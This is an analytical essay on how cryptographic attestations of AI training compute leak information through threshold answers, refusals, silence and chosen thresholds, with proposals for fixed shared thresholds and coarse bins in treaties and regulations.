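The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, a short piece of text, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta published a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters, which works out to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A developer that published a model's size and proved a bound on its training data would also reveal a bound on compute.

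To keep track of such combinations, a developer can count the possible strings of answers across all the figures together. With three thresholds each for total compute, number of chips and training time, there are at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of bins, so the answers leak at most 6 bits. By Mestel's result on related secrets, this limit also applies to the developer's budget and anything else connected with these figures. It is three times the 2 bits the developer would have counted from claims about compute alone.

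### From capability to compute

A claim about a model's test score is also evidence about its training compute, because models trained with more compute usually score higher. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate the compute of models whose developers disclose little. It collects models with known compute and scores, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, and uses the curves to find the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable.

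Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* applies this to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's researchers looked for Chinese models that might have passed the threshold by searching two leaderboards for models that scored higher than Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, which were both trained with just under that amount. A proof that a secret model outscored Llama-3 70B would have given them the same kind of evidence, even if the developer had refused to discuss compute.

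The inference weakens as algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates from three to 60. Suppose a reference model trained with 10^27 FLOP reached a certain score, and a developer proves that its new model has matched it. The table shows how much compute the new model would have needed.

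| Age of the reference model | If efficiency improves 2–6× a year | If efficiency improves 3–60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| One year | 1.7–5.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^26 |

The claim narrows the estimate considerably if the reference model is recent. But with a two-year-old model and the wider range of estimates, the lowest plausible figure is below the running example's entire range, so the claim may not rule anything out.

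The gain in efficiency may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both help large runs more than small ones, so a verifier who applied the industry's average gain to a small run could overestimate its efficiency and underestimate its compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing models whose compute is within a factor of √2 of a reference level. The capability of these models rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year on the paper's scale.

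Benchmark scores can be misleading about training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. A verifier who relied on the older relationship between scores and compute would have guessed that GPT-5 used more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* adds that this comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also raise a finished model's score by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

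A capability claim and a compute claim can together reveal how efficient a developer's methods are, even if neither describes them. Suppose a developer proves that its training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, and separately proves that the model matches a rival's year-old model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training must be more than ten times as efficient as the rival's was, well above the two- to sixfold gain over a year that the lower range of estimates would predict. Competitors would learn that the developer had found something worth copying.

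### What outsiders already know

Outside researchers can estimate the compute used in many secret training runs well enough that the running example's prior seems too wide. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence levels, based on 90% intervals. The interval extends a factor of about 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones. An estimate counts as confident if the developer has published the figure or enough detail to calculate it with little guesswork. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Even a speculative estimate's interval spans a factor of about 1,000, compared with 10,000 in the running example.

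The number of chips is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines developers' statements about electrical power with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Its figures for the end of 2025 are as follows.

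| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Upper ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

These figures put a rough ceiling on any single run. If OpenAI had used its whole fleet at 40% utilisation for 116 days, the run would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. A verifier could therefore have assigned very little probability to a run of 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP at that time, although the even prior assigns it 25%.

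No developer uses its whole fleet this way. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served users, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The share of the fleet used for a particular run is the large unknown, so a claim about that share could narrow estimates of the run's total compute without mentioning the total. If OpenAI proved that a 116-day run had used between 20% and 30% of its fleet, an observer could combine that with the public estimate of its chips and the usual range for utilisation to place the total between 7.5 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 4.4.

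Public figures for the largest runs are similar. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### What an attestation adds to a public estimate

Suppose a verifier starts with that estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and assumes errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the average Shannon leakage for an answer at California's threshold and for an answer at 10^27 FLOP, under each of Epoch AI's levels of confidence and under the even prior.

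| Prior | Probability of "above 10^26" | Leakage at 10^26 | Probability of "above 10^27" | Leakage at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 10^25 to 10^29 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 89% | 0.50 bits | 55% | 0.99 bits |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 97% | 0.21 bits | 57% | 0.98 bits |
| Confident (factor of 3) | 99.99% | 0.002 bits | 65% | 0.94 bits |

The better the public estimate, the less a verifier learns from the expected answer at a distant threshold. A developer that everyone believes to be far above 10^26 FLOP reveals almost nothing by proving it. But an answer about a threshold close to the estimate reveals nearly a full bit, however confident the estimate is. After the answer "above 10^27", the verifier with the confident estimate sees its 90% interval shrink from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4.5.

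Good public estimates do little to shorten a search for the exact figure. If the verifier already knows the right factor of ten, a binary search to within 1% takes eight questions instead of ten. The public evidence supplies only the first two bits, and the attestations supply the rest. The developer therefore can't cite outside estimates to argue that a series of precise claims is harmless.

An unexpected answer leaks more. If the verifier holds the "likely" estimate and the developer proves that its run was below 10^26 FLOP, that single answer leaks 4.9 bits. It also casts doubt on the assumptions behind the estimate, such as the usual utilisation or the relationship between scores and compute. Outsiders use the same assumptions for other developers' models, so one company's proof can sharpen estimates of its competitors' runs.

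A verifier who combines attestations with public estimates has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Epoch AI warns that compute estimates derived from benchmark scores shouldn't be used to study how benchmarks relate to compute. For the same reason, if a public estimate was derived from a model's high scores, a proof that the model scores highly adds much less than it would to an estimate based on chips and training time.

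## What refusals, silence and self-chosen claims reveal

A developer's refusal to answer a question about its training run can reveal as much as an answer. Suppose a verifier asks for a proof that the run exceeded 10^27 FLOP. If the run didn't exceed that figure, no such proof exists. So if the developer always supplies the proof when it can, its silence reveals that the answer is "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the silence leaks 1 bit, the same as a proof that the run was below the threshold.

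Silence reveals less if the developer sometimes withholds a proof it could give. If it withholds 20% of such proofs, it stays silent in 60% of cases: the 50% where it has no proof to give, plus 10% where it withholds one. Silence then raises the probability that the run was below the threshold from 50% to 83%, and leaks 0.74 bits. A refusal reveals nothing only if the developer refuses equally often for high and low figures.

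Refusals also add a third possible outcome to each question. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, but with refusals there are up to 3^10 = 59,049, which raises the maximum leakage from 10 bits to 15.8.

### Refusing when an answer would reveal too much

A cautious developer might answer threshold questions unless its figure is within 10% of the threshold. If it then refuses a question about 10^27 FLOP, the run must have used between 0.9 × 10^27 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The refusal leaks 5.5 bits of information, while either answer would have leaked about 1 bit.

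A smaller example shows how a verifier can exploit such a rule. Suppose a capability test has eight possible scores, from 1 to 8, and the developer refuses any question whose true answer would leave the verifier with fewer than three possible scores. The verifier first asks whether the score is above 7. If the score is 8, "yes" would leave only one possibility, so the developer refuses. For any other score, the developer answers "no". The refusal therefore identifies the score exactly, which is what the rule was supposed to prevent. After a "no", the verifier asks whether the score is above 6, then 5, 4 and 3, until the developer refuses. A refusal at each of these steps reveals a score of 7, 6, 5 or 4 respectively. The verifier cannot tell scores of 1, 2 and 3 apart.

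Computer scientists ran into this problem with databases that answer statistical questions about confidential records. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from Kobbi Nissim. A user learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The database refuses any question whose answer would reveal the value of a particular number. If the largest were more than 5, say 8, the user wouldn't know which of the three it was, so the database would answer. A refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

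In another of Nissim's examples, a refusal becomes revealing only after a later answer. The secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the database refuses any query whose answer would reveal a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

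*Glomarization FAQ* gives an everyday example in which someone denies having slept with W, Y and Z but won't comment on X, which suggests that they did sleep with X. The remedy is to refuse to comment on any of them, whatever the truth.

### Simulatable auditing

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim turned that remedy into a formal requirement called simulatable auditing. The auditor is whoever decides whether to answer a question, which here is the developer. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has never seen the secret could reach the same decisions from the questions and past answers alone:

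decision on question t = f(question 1, ..., question t, answer 1, ..., answer t − 1).

The verifier learns nothing from a refusal it could have predicted from the earlier answers. Every value that fits those answers leads to the same decision, so the posterior after the refusal equals the prior. The same reasoning applies to the simulator in a zero-knowledge proof.

For threshold questions, the developer has to consider both possible answers and refuse if either would reveal too much. The table compares this rule with the flawed one for the first question about the test score.

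| Is the score above... | Scores left by "yes" | Scores left by "no" | Flawed rule: refuse if the score is | Simulatable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 1–7 | 8 | always refuse |
| 6 | 7–8 | 1–6 | 7 or 8 | always refuse |
| 5 | 6–8 | 1–5 | never refuse | always answer |
| 4 | 5–8 | 1–4 | never refuse | always answer |

The 2-bit limit, which keeps the first threshold between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, is simulatable for the same reason. It depends on the probabilities of both answers. If the developer applied the limit only to the true answer, its refusals would leak information about that answer.

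The drawback is that the developer refuses many harmless questions. With eight equally likely scores, it refuses four of the seven possible first questions, although the true answer to those four would have been harmless 81% of the time. After answering one question, it refuses every further question whose answer could give the verifier new information.

In the running example, suppose every answer must leave a range of possible values spanning at least a factor of ten. The developer proves that its run was above 10^26 FLOP, and a treaty body then asks whether it exceeded a limit of 5 × 10^26. "Below" would leave a range spanning only a factor of five, so the developer refuses to answer and the treaty body can't enforce its limit, even though the answer would have been an acceptable "above" in 77% of the remaining cases.

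For some databases, a strict version of the rule would forbid every question. Suppose each record states whether a patient has a certain disease. Any total could equal the number of patients counted, which would reveal that they all have the disease. Shmatikov notes that this problem gives auditors a reason to look at the actual data, but doing so makes their refusals leak information.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes instead to calculate what each refusal reveals and include it when judging later questions. The developer could then respond to "Is the score above 6?" by refusing for scores of 6, 7 and 8 and answering "no" for the rest. A refusal would leave three possible scores and an answer would leave five, so both are acceptable. But the verifier would learn the same thing as if it had asked whether the score was above 5, so the two sides might as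 well agree in advance on a list of safe thresholds.

Simulatable auditing is harder with several verifiers. Suppose the developer privately tells one verifier whether the score is above 4, and another verifier then asks whether it is above 5. If the first answer was "yes", a "no" now would show anyone who knew both answers that the score is exactly 5, so the developer refuses. If the first answer was "no", the second must also be "no" and adds no information, so the developer gives it. A refusal therefore reveals to the second verifier that the confidential first answer was "yes". To avoid this, the developer has to show all its answers to every verifier, or track each verifier's answers separately and accept that verifiers may combine them.

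### The unravelling argument

Silence can reveal information even if nobody has asked a question. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie. If it promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If it promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

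The argument depends on five premises:

- The seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers know that it does.
- The seller can prove any true statement about the quality but no false one.
- Proof is free.
- The seller wants buyers to think the quality is as high as possible, and they know this.
- Buyers take the seller's motives into account, so they treat silence as bad news.

Suppose investors think more compute makes a developer more valuable. They would pay $10 million for a stake in a developer whose largest run was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and $10 million more for each further factor of ten. If there are four equally common groups of developers and all stay silent, investors pay the average of $25 million. Developers in the top group can get $40 million by proving their figure, so they do. The average for the rest falls to $20 million, so those worth $30 million now gain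 from a proof. Once they prove their figure, the average falls to $15 million, and those worth $20 million do the same. Only the bottom group is still silent, which identifies it. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues within each group with finer thresholds until investors know every figure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result without reasoning round by round. A seller can always prove its product's exact quality, so it never makes a claim that leads buyers to underestimate that quality. Buyers who understand the seller's strategy are right on average. If they never underestimate the quality, they can't overestimate it either, so their estimate is always correct. Milgrom rules out an outcome where buyers ignore every claim and the seller therefore says nothing useful, because buyers would have no good reason to ignore a precise proof.

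### Does silence about compute unravel?

The argument assumes that claims are truthful, and cryptography or secure hardware would meet that assumption better than most markets do. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the argument normally relies on antifraud laws to keep sellers truthful. A sound range proof prevents false claims without a court, provided the committed number is correct. It also works for any threshold, so a developer can't claim that the technology only supports vague statements.

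But proofs cost money. Suppose one costs $5 million, and investors still pay $10 million more per factor of ten, with proportional amounts for fractions of a factor. If the silent developers are between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, their average is half a factor of ten below the top of that range. A developer at 10^26 would gain only the $5 million that the proof costs, so unravelling stops there. Silence still reveals that the run was in the lowest factor of ten, which is 2 bits. The $5 million is plausible, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a training overhead of 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. But developers pay most of this before the first claim. Once a developer has a reliable commitment to its total, each additional range proof is cheap, so cost no longer explains its silence.

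Some developers may be unable to prove anything. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by Dye that if some sellers don't know their product's quality, sellers who know theirs is low can hide among them. Developers without a proof system provide similar cover. Suppose half of all developers have no such system and proof is free for the rest. Those that can prove their figure do best to stay silent if it is below about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. About 71% of developers are then silent, and silence reveals only 0.5 bits. A developer loses this cover once it proves a claim, because everyone then knows it can prove others.

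Ignorance may not protect a developer that controls its own testing, for example by secretly deciding how thoroughly to test a model for dangerous capabilities. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and can misreport the findings only to a limited extent. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered.

The weakest premise is that everyone knows which way the developer wants to shift the estimate. Investors may reward a high compute figure, but a treaty body may treat it as a breach. If the treaty body is the only audience, the argument reverses, because developers with the lowest figures prove them first and silence suggests a large run. A registration law can support the opposite inference. If New York makes its register public, a developer's absence from it will suggest that it has no model above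 10^26 operations, as long as people expect developers to obey the law.

When audiences have different preferences, silence may be the best choice for large and small developers alike. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that differences between consumers can lead a firm to hide its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure costs nothing. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) studies senders who are uncertain about their audience's preferences. Suppose a developer can prove that its run was ten times larger than people assumed. It thinks its next audience is equally likely to be an investor who would pay $10 million more after seeing the proof or a regulator whose scrutiny would cost it $10 million. The developer would gain or lose $10 million by giving the proof, while staying silent has the same average result without the risk.

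Silence means different things in different models of voluntary disclosure. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001), firms unsure how investors will react may disclose fairly bad news and withhold fairly good news. *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment* (Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan, 2011) finds that managers with long-term stakes in their firm disclose only extremely good and extremely bad news. If AI developers followed that pattern and made claims only about runs in the lowest and highest factors of ten, silence would place a run between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP and leak 1 bit. A verifier can learn from silence whenever a developer's decision to stay silent depends on the figure and the verifier understands how.

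Many people don't treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review evidence from real markets and conclude that unravelling often doesn't happen. An intelligence service that follows the same few developers for years gets much more feedback than an ordinary customer, so developers shouldn't count on it making the same mistake.

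### Thresholds the prover picks

A developer that does make a claim can reveal more through its choice of threshold than through the proof. Suppose it announces that its run used less than 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a law had set that threshold, the run could be anywhere from 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^26, and the claim would leak 1.4 bits. But if the developer chose the number to make its run look as small as possible, it would have claimed a lower threshold for a run of 2 × 10^26. Readers would naturally infer that it rounded its figure up to two digits, which puts the run between 3.0 and 3.1 × 10^26 and leaks 8.1 bits. A proof of "below 10^27" would raise less suspicion, because there is an obvious reason to choose a round number or a legal limit that doesn't depend on the secret figure.

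The same problem can arise before training begins. In the proof system of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer first commits to a maximum FLOP count. If it sets this maximum 3% above its planned total, it reveals the plan almost exactly. It could use the legal limit as its maximum instead.

A developer that keeps proving tighter limits can reveal its figure without the verifier asking anything. Suppose the true figure is 3.05 × 10^26, and the developer tries to reassure a treaty body by lowering its claimed limit by 10% each quarter. It proves that the run was below 4.00, then 3.60, then 3.24 × 10^26. It can't prove the next limit, 2.92 × 10^26, so it stops. Observers who have noticed the pattern conclude that the figure is between 2.92 and 3.24 × 10^26, a range whose top is 11% above its bottom. A verifier using binary search would need about seven questions to reach this precision.

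Choosing which tests to report has a similar effect. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's pieces of data. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer has run ten equally difficult tests of dangerous capabilities and publishes its three lowest scores, 12%, 15% and 20%. A careful reader will conclude that the other seven are at least 20%.

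### Removing the prover's choices

A treaty or law can prevent these leaks by removing the choices that might depend on the secret, for example by making answers compulsory for everyone. If every developer has to state whether its largest run exceeded 10^27 FLOP, nobody can learn anything from who volunteers. But the answer itself still reveals 1 bit under the even prior, twice as much as silence did when half of developers had no proof system. Compulsory answers therefore protect a developer from pressure to make more precise claims, but they also stop it from hiding among developers that can't make any.

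The verifier has to require answers from every party, including small developers it has no interest in, and punish those that don't answer. If the fine is smaller than the benefit of hiding a breach, violators will pay it, and paying becomes a sign of guilt. Mandatory disclosure laws can also be hard to pass. Dranove and Jin cite Wilson's argument that the benefits of such laws are spread over millions of consumers, while the costs fall on a few sellers with a strong incentive to resist.

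Technical failures can make silence ambiguous again. Suppose faults prevent 5% of honest proofs, 10% of developers are over a treaty limit, and all of these violators falsely report a fault. Then 69% of the developers reporting a fault are violators, and an honest developer with broken equipment looks guilty. An independent inspector who can confirm a fault without seeing the compute figure would help tell the two groups apart.

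A fixed schedule removes the choice of when to make a claim. If a developer volunteers a proof of "below 10^27" every month and then stops, observers will suspect that its total has passed the threshold. Financial regulation already uses fixed schedules. Dranove and Jin note that the US Securities and Exchange Act requires public companies to file unaudited statements every quarter and audited ones every year. But a schedule doesn't hide the date on which a growing total crosses a threshold, and a verifier with an urgent suspicion has to wait for the next report. Violators also know when each report is due, so a developer could temporarily reduce the number of chips it uses for training before that date, although it couldn't reduce its lifetime compute total.

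Developers can also issue claims whether or not anyone asks. Verifiers then can't choose each threshold based on earlier answers, and onlookers can't learn anything from the questions. But verifiers also can't follow up on a suspicious answer, and public claims reach rivals who would have had no right to ask. A developer can avoid informing rivals by encrypting its reports for the treaty body and making them all the same length, so that outsiders see only that a report arrived on time.

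A treaty can combine all three rules by requiring every party to report on the same thresholds on the same dates without waiting for a request. It could make evasion harder by drawing the dates by public lottery, which wouldn't depend on anyone's secret either. If each month had a one-in-three chance of a check, there would still be four a year on average, but violators couldn't prepare for them. But the gaps between checks would vary, and about 9% of breaches would go unchecked for more than six months.

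## Fixing thresholds and using coarse bins

The first design rule is that both sides agree on the full list of permitted thresholds before the prover gives any answer, and never add to it. This prevents the verifier from searching for a secret figure, because such a search requires new thresholds. The verifier may still ask about any threshold on the list, in any order and as often as it likes.

A fixed list of m thresholds divides the possible values into k = m + 1 bins, and the verifier cannot use the permitted claims to distinguish values in the same bin. If the secret does not change, the min-entropy leakage is therefore at most log2 k bits, however often the verifier asks.

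This cap holds for every prior, so it can greatly overstate what a particular verifier learns. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example of ten systems running side by side, where the cap is 4.1 bits but the true leakage is 0.13 bits. Removing a threshold from the list is always safe, because the remaining answers follow from those the old list allowed, but moving one isn't safe, because it also adds a new threshold.

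The software that produces the answers must also follow the list. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) describes an automatic test for this. To check that a program sorts secrets into at most four groups, a tool searches for five secrets that produce five different outputs. If it covers every path through the program and finds none, the program can't leak more than 2 bits. The paper applies the method to known flaws in the Linux operating system. In one 63-line routine, a very large number supplied by the user made a subtraction wrap around, and the program then returned secret data. Checking that routine took about a minute and a half. For three other Linux flaws, the method also proved that the official patch had closed the leak. Attestation software with a flaw like the subtraction error would have bins that nobody had agreed to.

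### How many bins, and where

The table applies the rule to the running example. The rival in the fourth column is trying to guess the figure to within a factor of two, and has a 15% chance of success before seeing any answers.

| Permitted thresholds (FLOP) | Leakage | Remaining range, upper ÷ lower limit | Rival's chance of a good guess | What the verifier can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 only | 1 bit | 10 if below, 1,000 if above | 30% | One duty, such as registration |
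| 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 | 2 bits | 10 | 60% | Three levels of duty |
| Seven, spaced by a factor of 3.2 | 3 bits | 3.2 | 100% | Seven levels of duty |

Going from four bins to eight removes the developer's last protection against this rival. It also lets the verifier enforce limits at four more values, which is useful only if the law sets limits there.

Suppose the law forbids runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the permitted thresholds are the three powers of ten. If the verifier acts on the threshold at 10^26, it will stop lawful runs between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26, which make up 17% of the prior. If it acts on 10^27, it will miss violations between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27, which make up 8%. Using eight bins of half the size adds a threshold at 3.2 × 10^26. Acting on that threshold would stop lawful runs that make up only 5% of the prior, but a verifier that acted on 10^27 would still miss the same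 violations.

Moving the threshold from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26 before the first answer solves the problem and keeps the number of bins at four. The bins now differ in width, but the min-entropy leakage under the even prior is still 2 bits. A developer in the bin from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 reveals somewhat more than before, because its range now spans a factor of five instead of ten.

Coarse bins also deprive the verifier of early warning. A run of 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP looks the same as one of 1.1 × 10^26, so the verifier can't tell which developers are close to the limit.

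### Edges that trigger no duty

Suppose developers must register runs above 10^26 FLOP, a treaty bans runs above 10^28, and no rule mentions 10^27. For a run between 10^26 and 10^27, a verifier checks whether the developer has registered it, and does the same for a run between 10^27 and 10^28. The edge at 10^27 therefore can't change any compliance decision, but it still helps the rival estimate the run's size. Removing this edge reduces the leakage from 2 bits to 1.6 and the rival's chance of a good guess from 60% to 45%.

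A treaty body might want the edge at 10^27 as a warning that a developer is approaching the ban. The treaty should then say what happens at that edge, such as the start of monthly inspections, so that the parties can weigh the edge's benefit against the information it leaks. The EU's rules attach duties to a threshold in this way. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that ordinary general-purpose models carry transparency and documentation duties, and that those above 10^25 FLOP also require safety assessments and measures to reduce risk.

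### Revising a limit

The rule against adding thresholds conflicts with the need to keep limits up to date. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold, which the Commission can do on its own authority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that by April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

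Suppose a regulator raises a limit from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer has already proved that its run was above the old limit, and now proves that it was below the new one so that its duties no longer apply. Anyone who sees both answers knows the figure to within a factor of three, which is precise enough for the rival. The revision adds only a third bin, so the cap on the average leak rises from 1 bit to 1.6. But the answers leak 3.1 bits about the runs between the two limits, whose developers the revision was meant to relieve, because only 12% of runs fall there under the even prior.

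One solution is to apply the new limit only to runs that start after the change, so that each run is subject to a single limit. Developers of older models will then still have duties that don't apply to new models of the same size, and they will probably resent this.

Alternatively, the regulator can announce all possible future limits at the start, such as every power of ten, and count them towards the cap immediately. Raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 then creates no new cut. But the limit can move only in large steps. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and for much of that time the limit will be too low or too high.

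Where the EU moves its threshold matters for the same reason. If it chose 10^26, matching California and New York, a developer subject to all three laws would reveal nothing new. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would divide the range at a new point, which could narrow the estimate of the developer's compute.

### Regimes with different bins

Two regimes can each follow the rule and still undermine each other. Suppose one uses thresholds at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, and the other uses 3.2 × 10^25, 3.2 × 10^26, 3.2 × 10^27 and 3.2 × 10^28. Neither regime alone narrows a run's compute to less than a factor of ten, except at the ends of the range, where the limit is a factor of 3.2. Together, their seven thresholds form the eight half-size bins in the table, so anyone who sees both sets of answers knows any run's compute to within a factor of 3.2.

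Thresholds that nearly coincide are worse. If one regime uses 10^27 and the other 1.2 × 10^27, a run between them is known to within 20%. Under the even prior, only 2% of runs fall in that range, but the answers reveal 5.7 bits about each of them. The cap limits only the number of bins, so parties that want to protect every developer also need to agree on a minimum bin width.

Statistical agencies have long dealt with this problem, which they call disclosure by differencing. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives the example of two tables, one counting people aged 15 to 19 and the other those aged 15 to 18. Subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for 19-year-olds, which neither table contains.

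Census offices face the same problem when they publish figures for overlapping sets of districts. Subtracting one figure from another can reveal the count for a sliver between two boundaries, where very few people may live. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* explains that Scotland's census used only one set of small areas for this reason. For the 2001 census, the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, published exact counts for one set of areas and built nearly all other areas by combining those. Where a boundary cut through one of the original areas, the office assigned the whole area to the side where most of its people lived.

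AI regulators could likewise choose all their thresholds from one shared list. A regulator who wanted a limit at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to use the nearest entry, which might be 10^27, and accept that the rule would miss some runs it was meant to cover. Existing compute thresholds already fit a list of powers of ten, because the EU uses 10^23 and 10^25 and the American states use 10^26. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the US federal government also used 10^26, for a reporting rule it has since withdrawn. However, no agreement keeps these thresholds aligned, so any of these governments could choose a number outside the list at its next revision.

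The regulators would also have to count compute in the same way, because two counting rules applied to one threshold act like two thresholds set close together. Suppose one regulator counts only the main training run, and another also counts later fine-tuning. A developer's compute is below 10^26 FLOP by the first method and above it by the second. If fine-tuning adds at most 10% to the main run's compute, the main run must have used between 0.91 and 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP.

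If one regulator needs more detail than another, they can use nested bins, where every edge of a coarse bin is also an edge of a fine one. A treaty body might use the eight half-size bins while national regulators use the four bins that each span a factor of ten. The fine answer determines the coarse one, so all of them together learn no more than the treaty body does alone, which is at most 3 bits.

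Gale (2023) describes nested map squares at the ONS, with sides of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 metres. The size used in each place depends on the records there. A developer couldn't safely set its bin widths this way, because a width chosen after looking at its own figure would leak information.

### Figures close to an edge

Fixed bins protect a figure only while it stays in one bin. When a growing total crosses from one bin into the next, the date of the crossing reveals the total at that time, however wide the bins are.

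Early notification can avoid this for a single training run. Under the EU guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of expecting to meet it. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady speed, and the developer sends its notice on day 51. If the run crossed 10^25 FLOP in the previous two weeks, its total will be between 1.96 and 2.70 × 10^25. A notice sent at the planning stage reveals only that the total will exceed 10^25. Developers can usually send it that early because they must reserve the chips for a large run in advance.

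A rolling total, such as the compute used in the past 12 months, can cross the same edge many times. A gap between the upward and downward triggers reduces the number of crossings the verifier sees. In the table, the developer's status changes to "above" when its rolling total exceeds 10^27 FLOP. With a single trigger, the status changes back as soon as the total falls below 10^27, but with a gap, it changes back only when the total falls below 5 × 10^26.

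| Month | Rolling total (10^27 FLOP) | Status with a single trigger | Status with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.92 | below | below |
| February | 1.04 | above | above |
| March | 0.97 | below | above |
| April | 1.06 | above | above |
| May | 0.90 | below | above |
| June | 0.70 | below | above |
| July | 0.45 | below | below |

The single trigger produces four changes, each of which shows that the total was close to 10^27 at a known date. The gap reduces the number of changes to two. In June, the verifier knows only that the total is at least 5 × 10^26. Frequent changes are also unlikely with a gap this wide, because a developer that had spread its training evenly over the past year would have to stop for six months before its total halved.

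The gap doesn't hide the first crossing, and it doesn't help protect a lifetime total, which never falls. It also means that an "above" result no longer proves that a developer is currently over 10^27. In June, this developer still has the duties of a much larger one. That may be acceptable for reporting duties, but a treaty body needs to know promptly whether a violator has returned to compliance.

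### Are compute totals the right thing to check?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises a more basic objection in its 2026 working draft on compute verification between rival states. It argues that total training FLOP isn't enough to judge whether a state is obeying the rules that matter, such as keeping an AI model's reasoning readable to humans, deploying only approved models, and preventing uses like covert influence campaigns. A state could train a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and obey all of these rules or break them all, so neither smaller bins nor the exact total would show whether it had complied.

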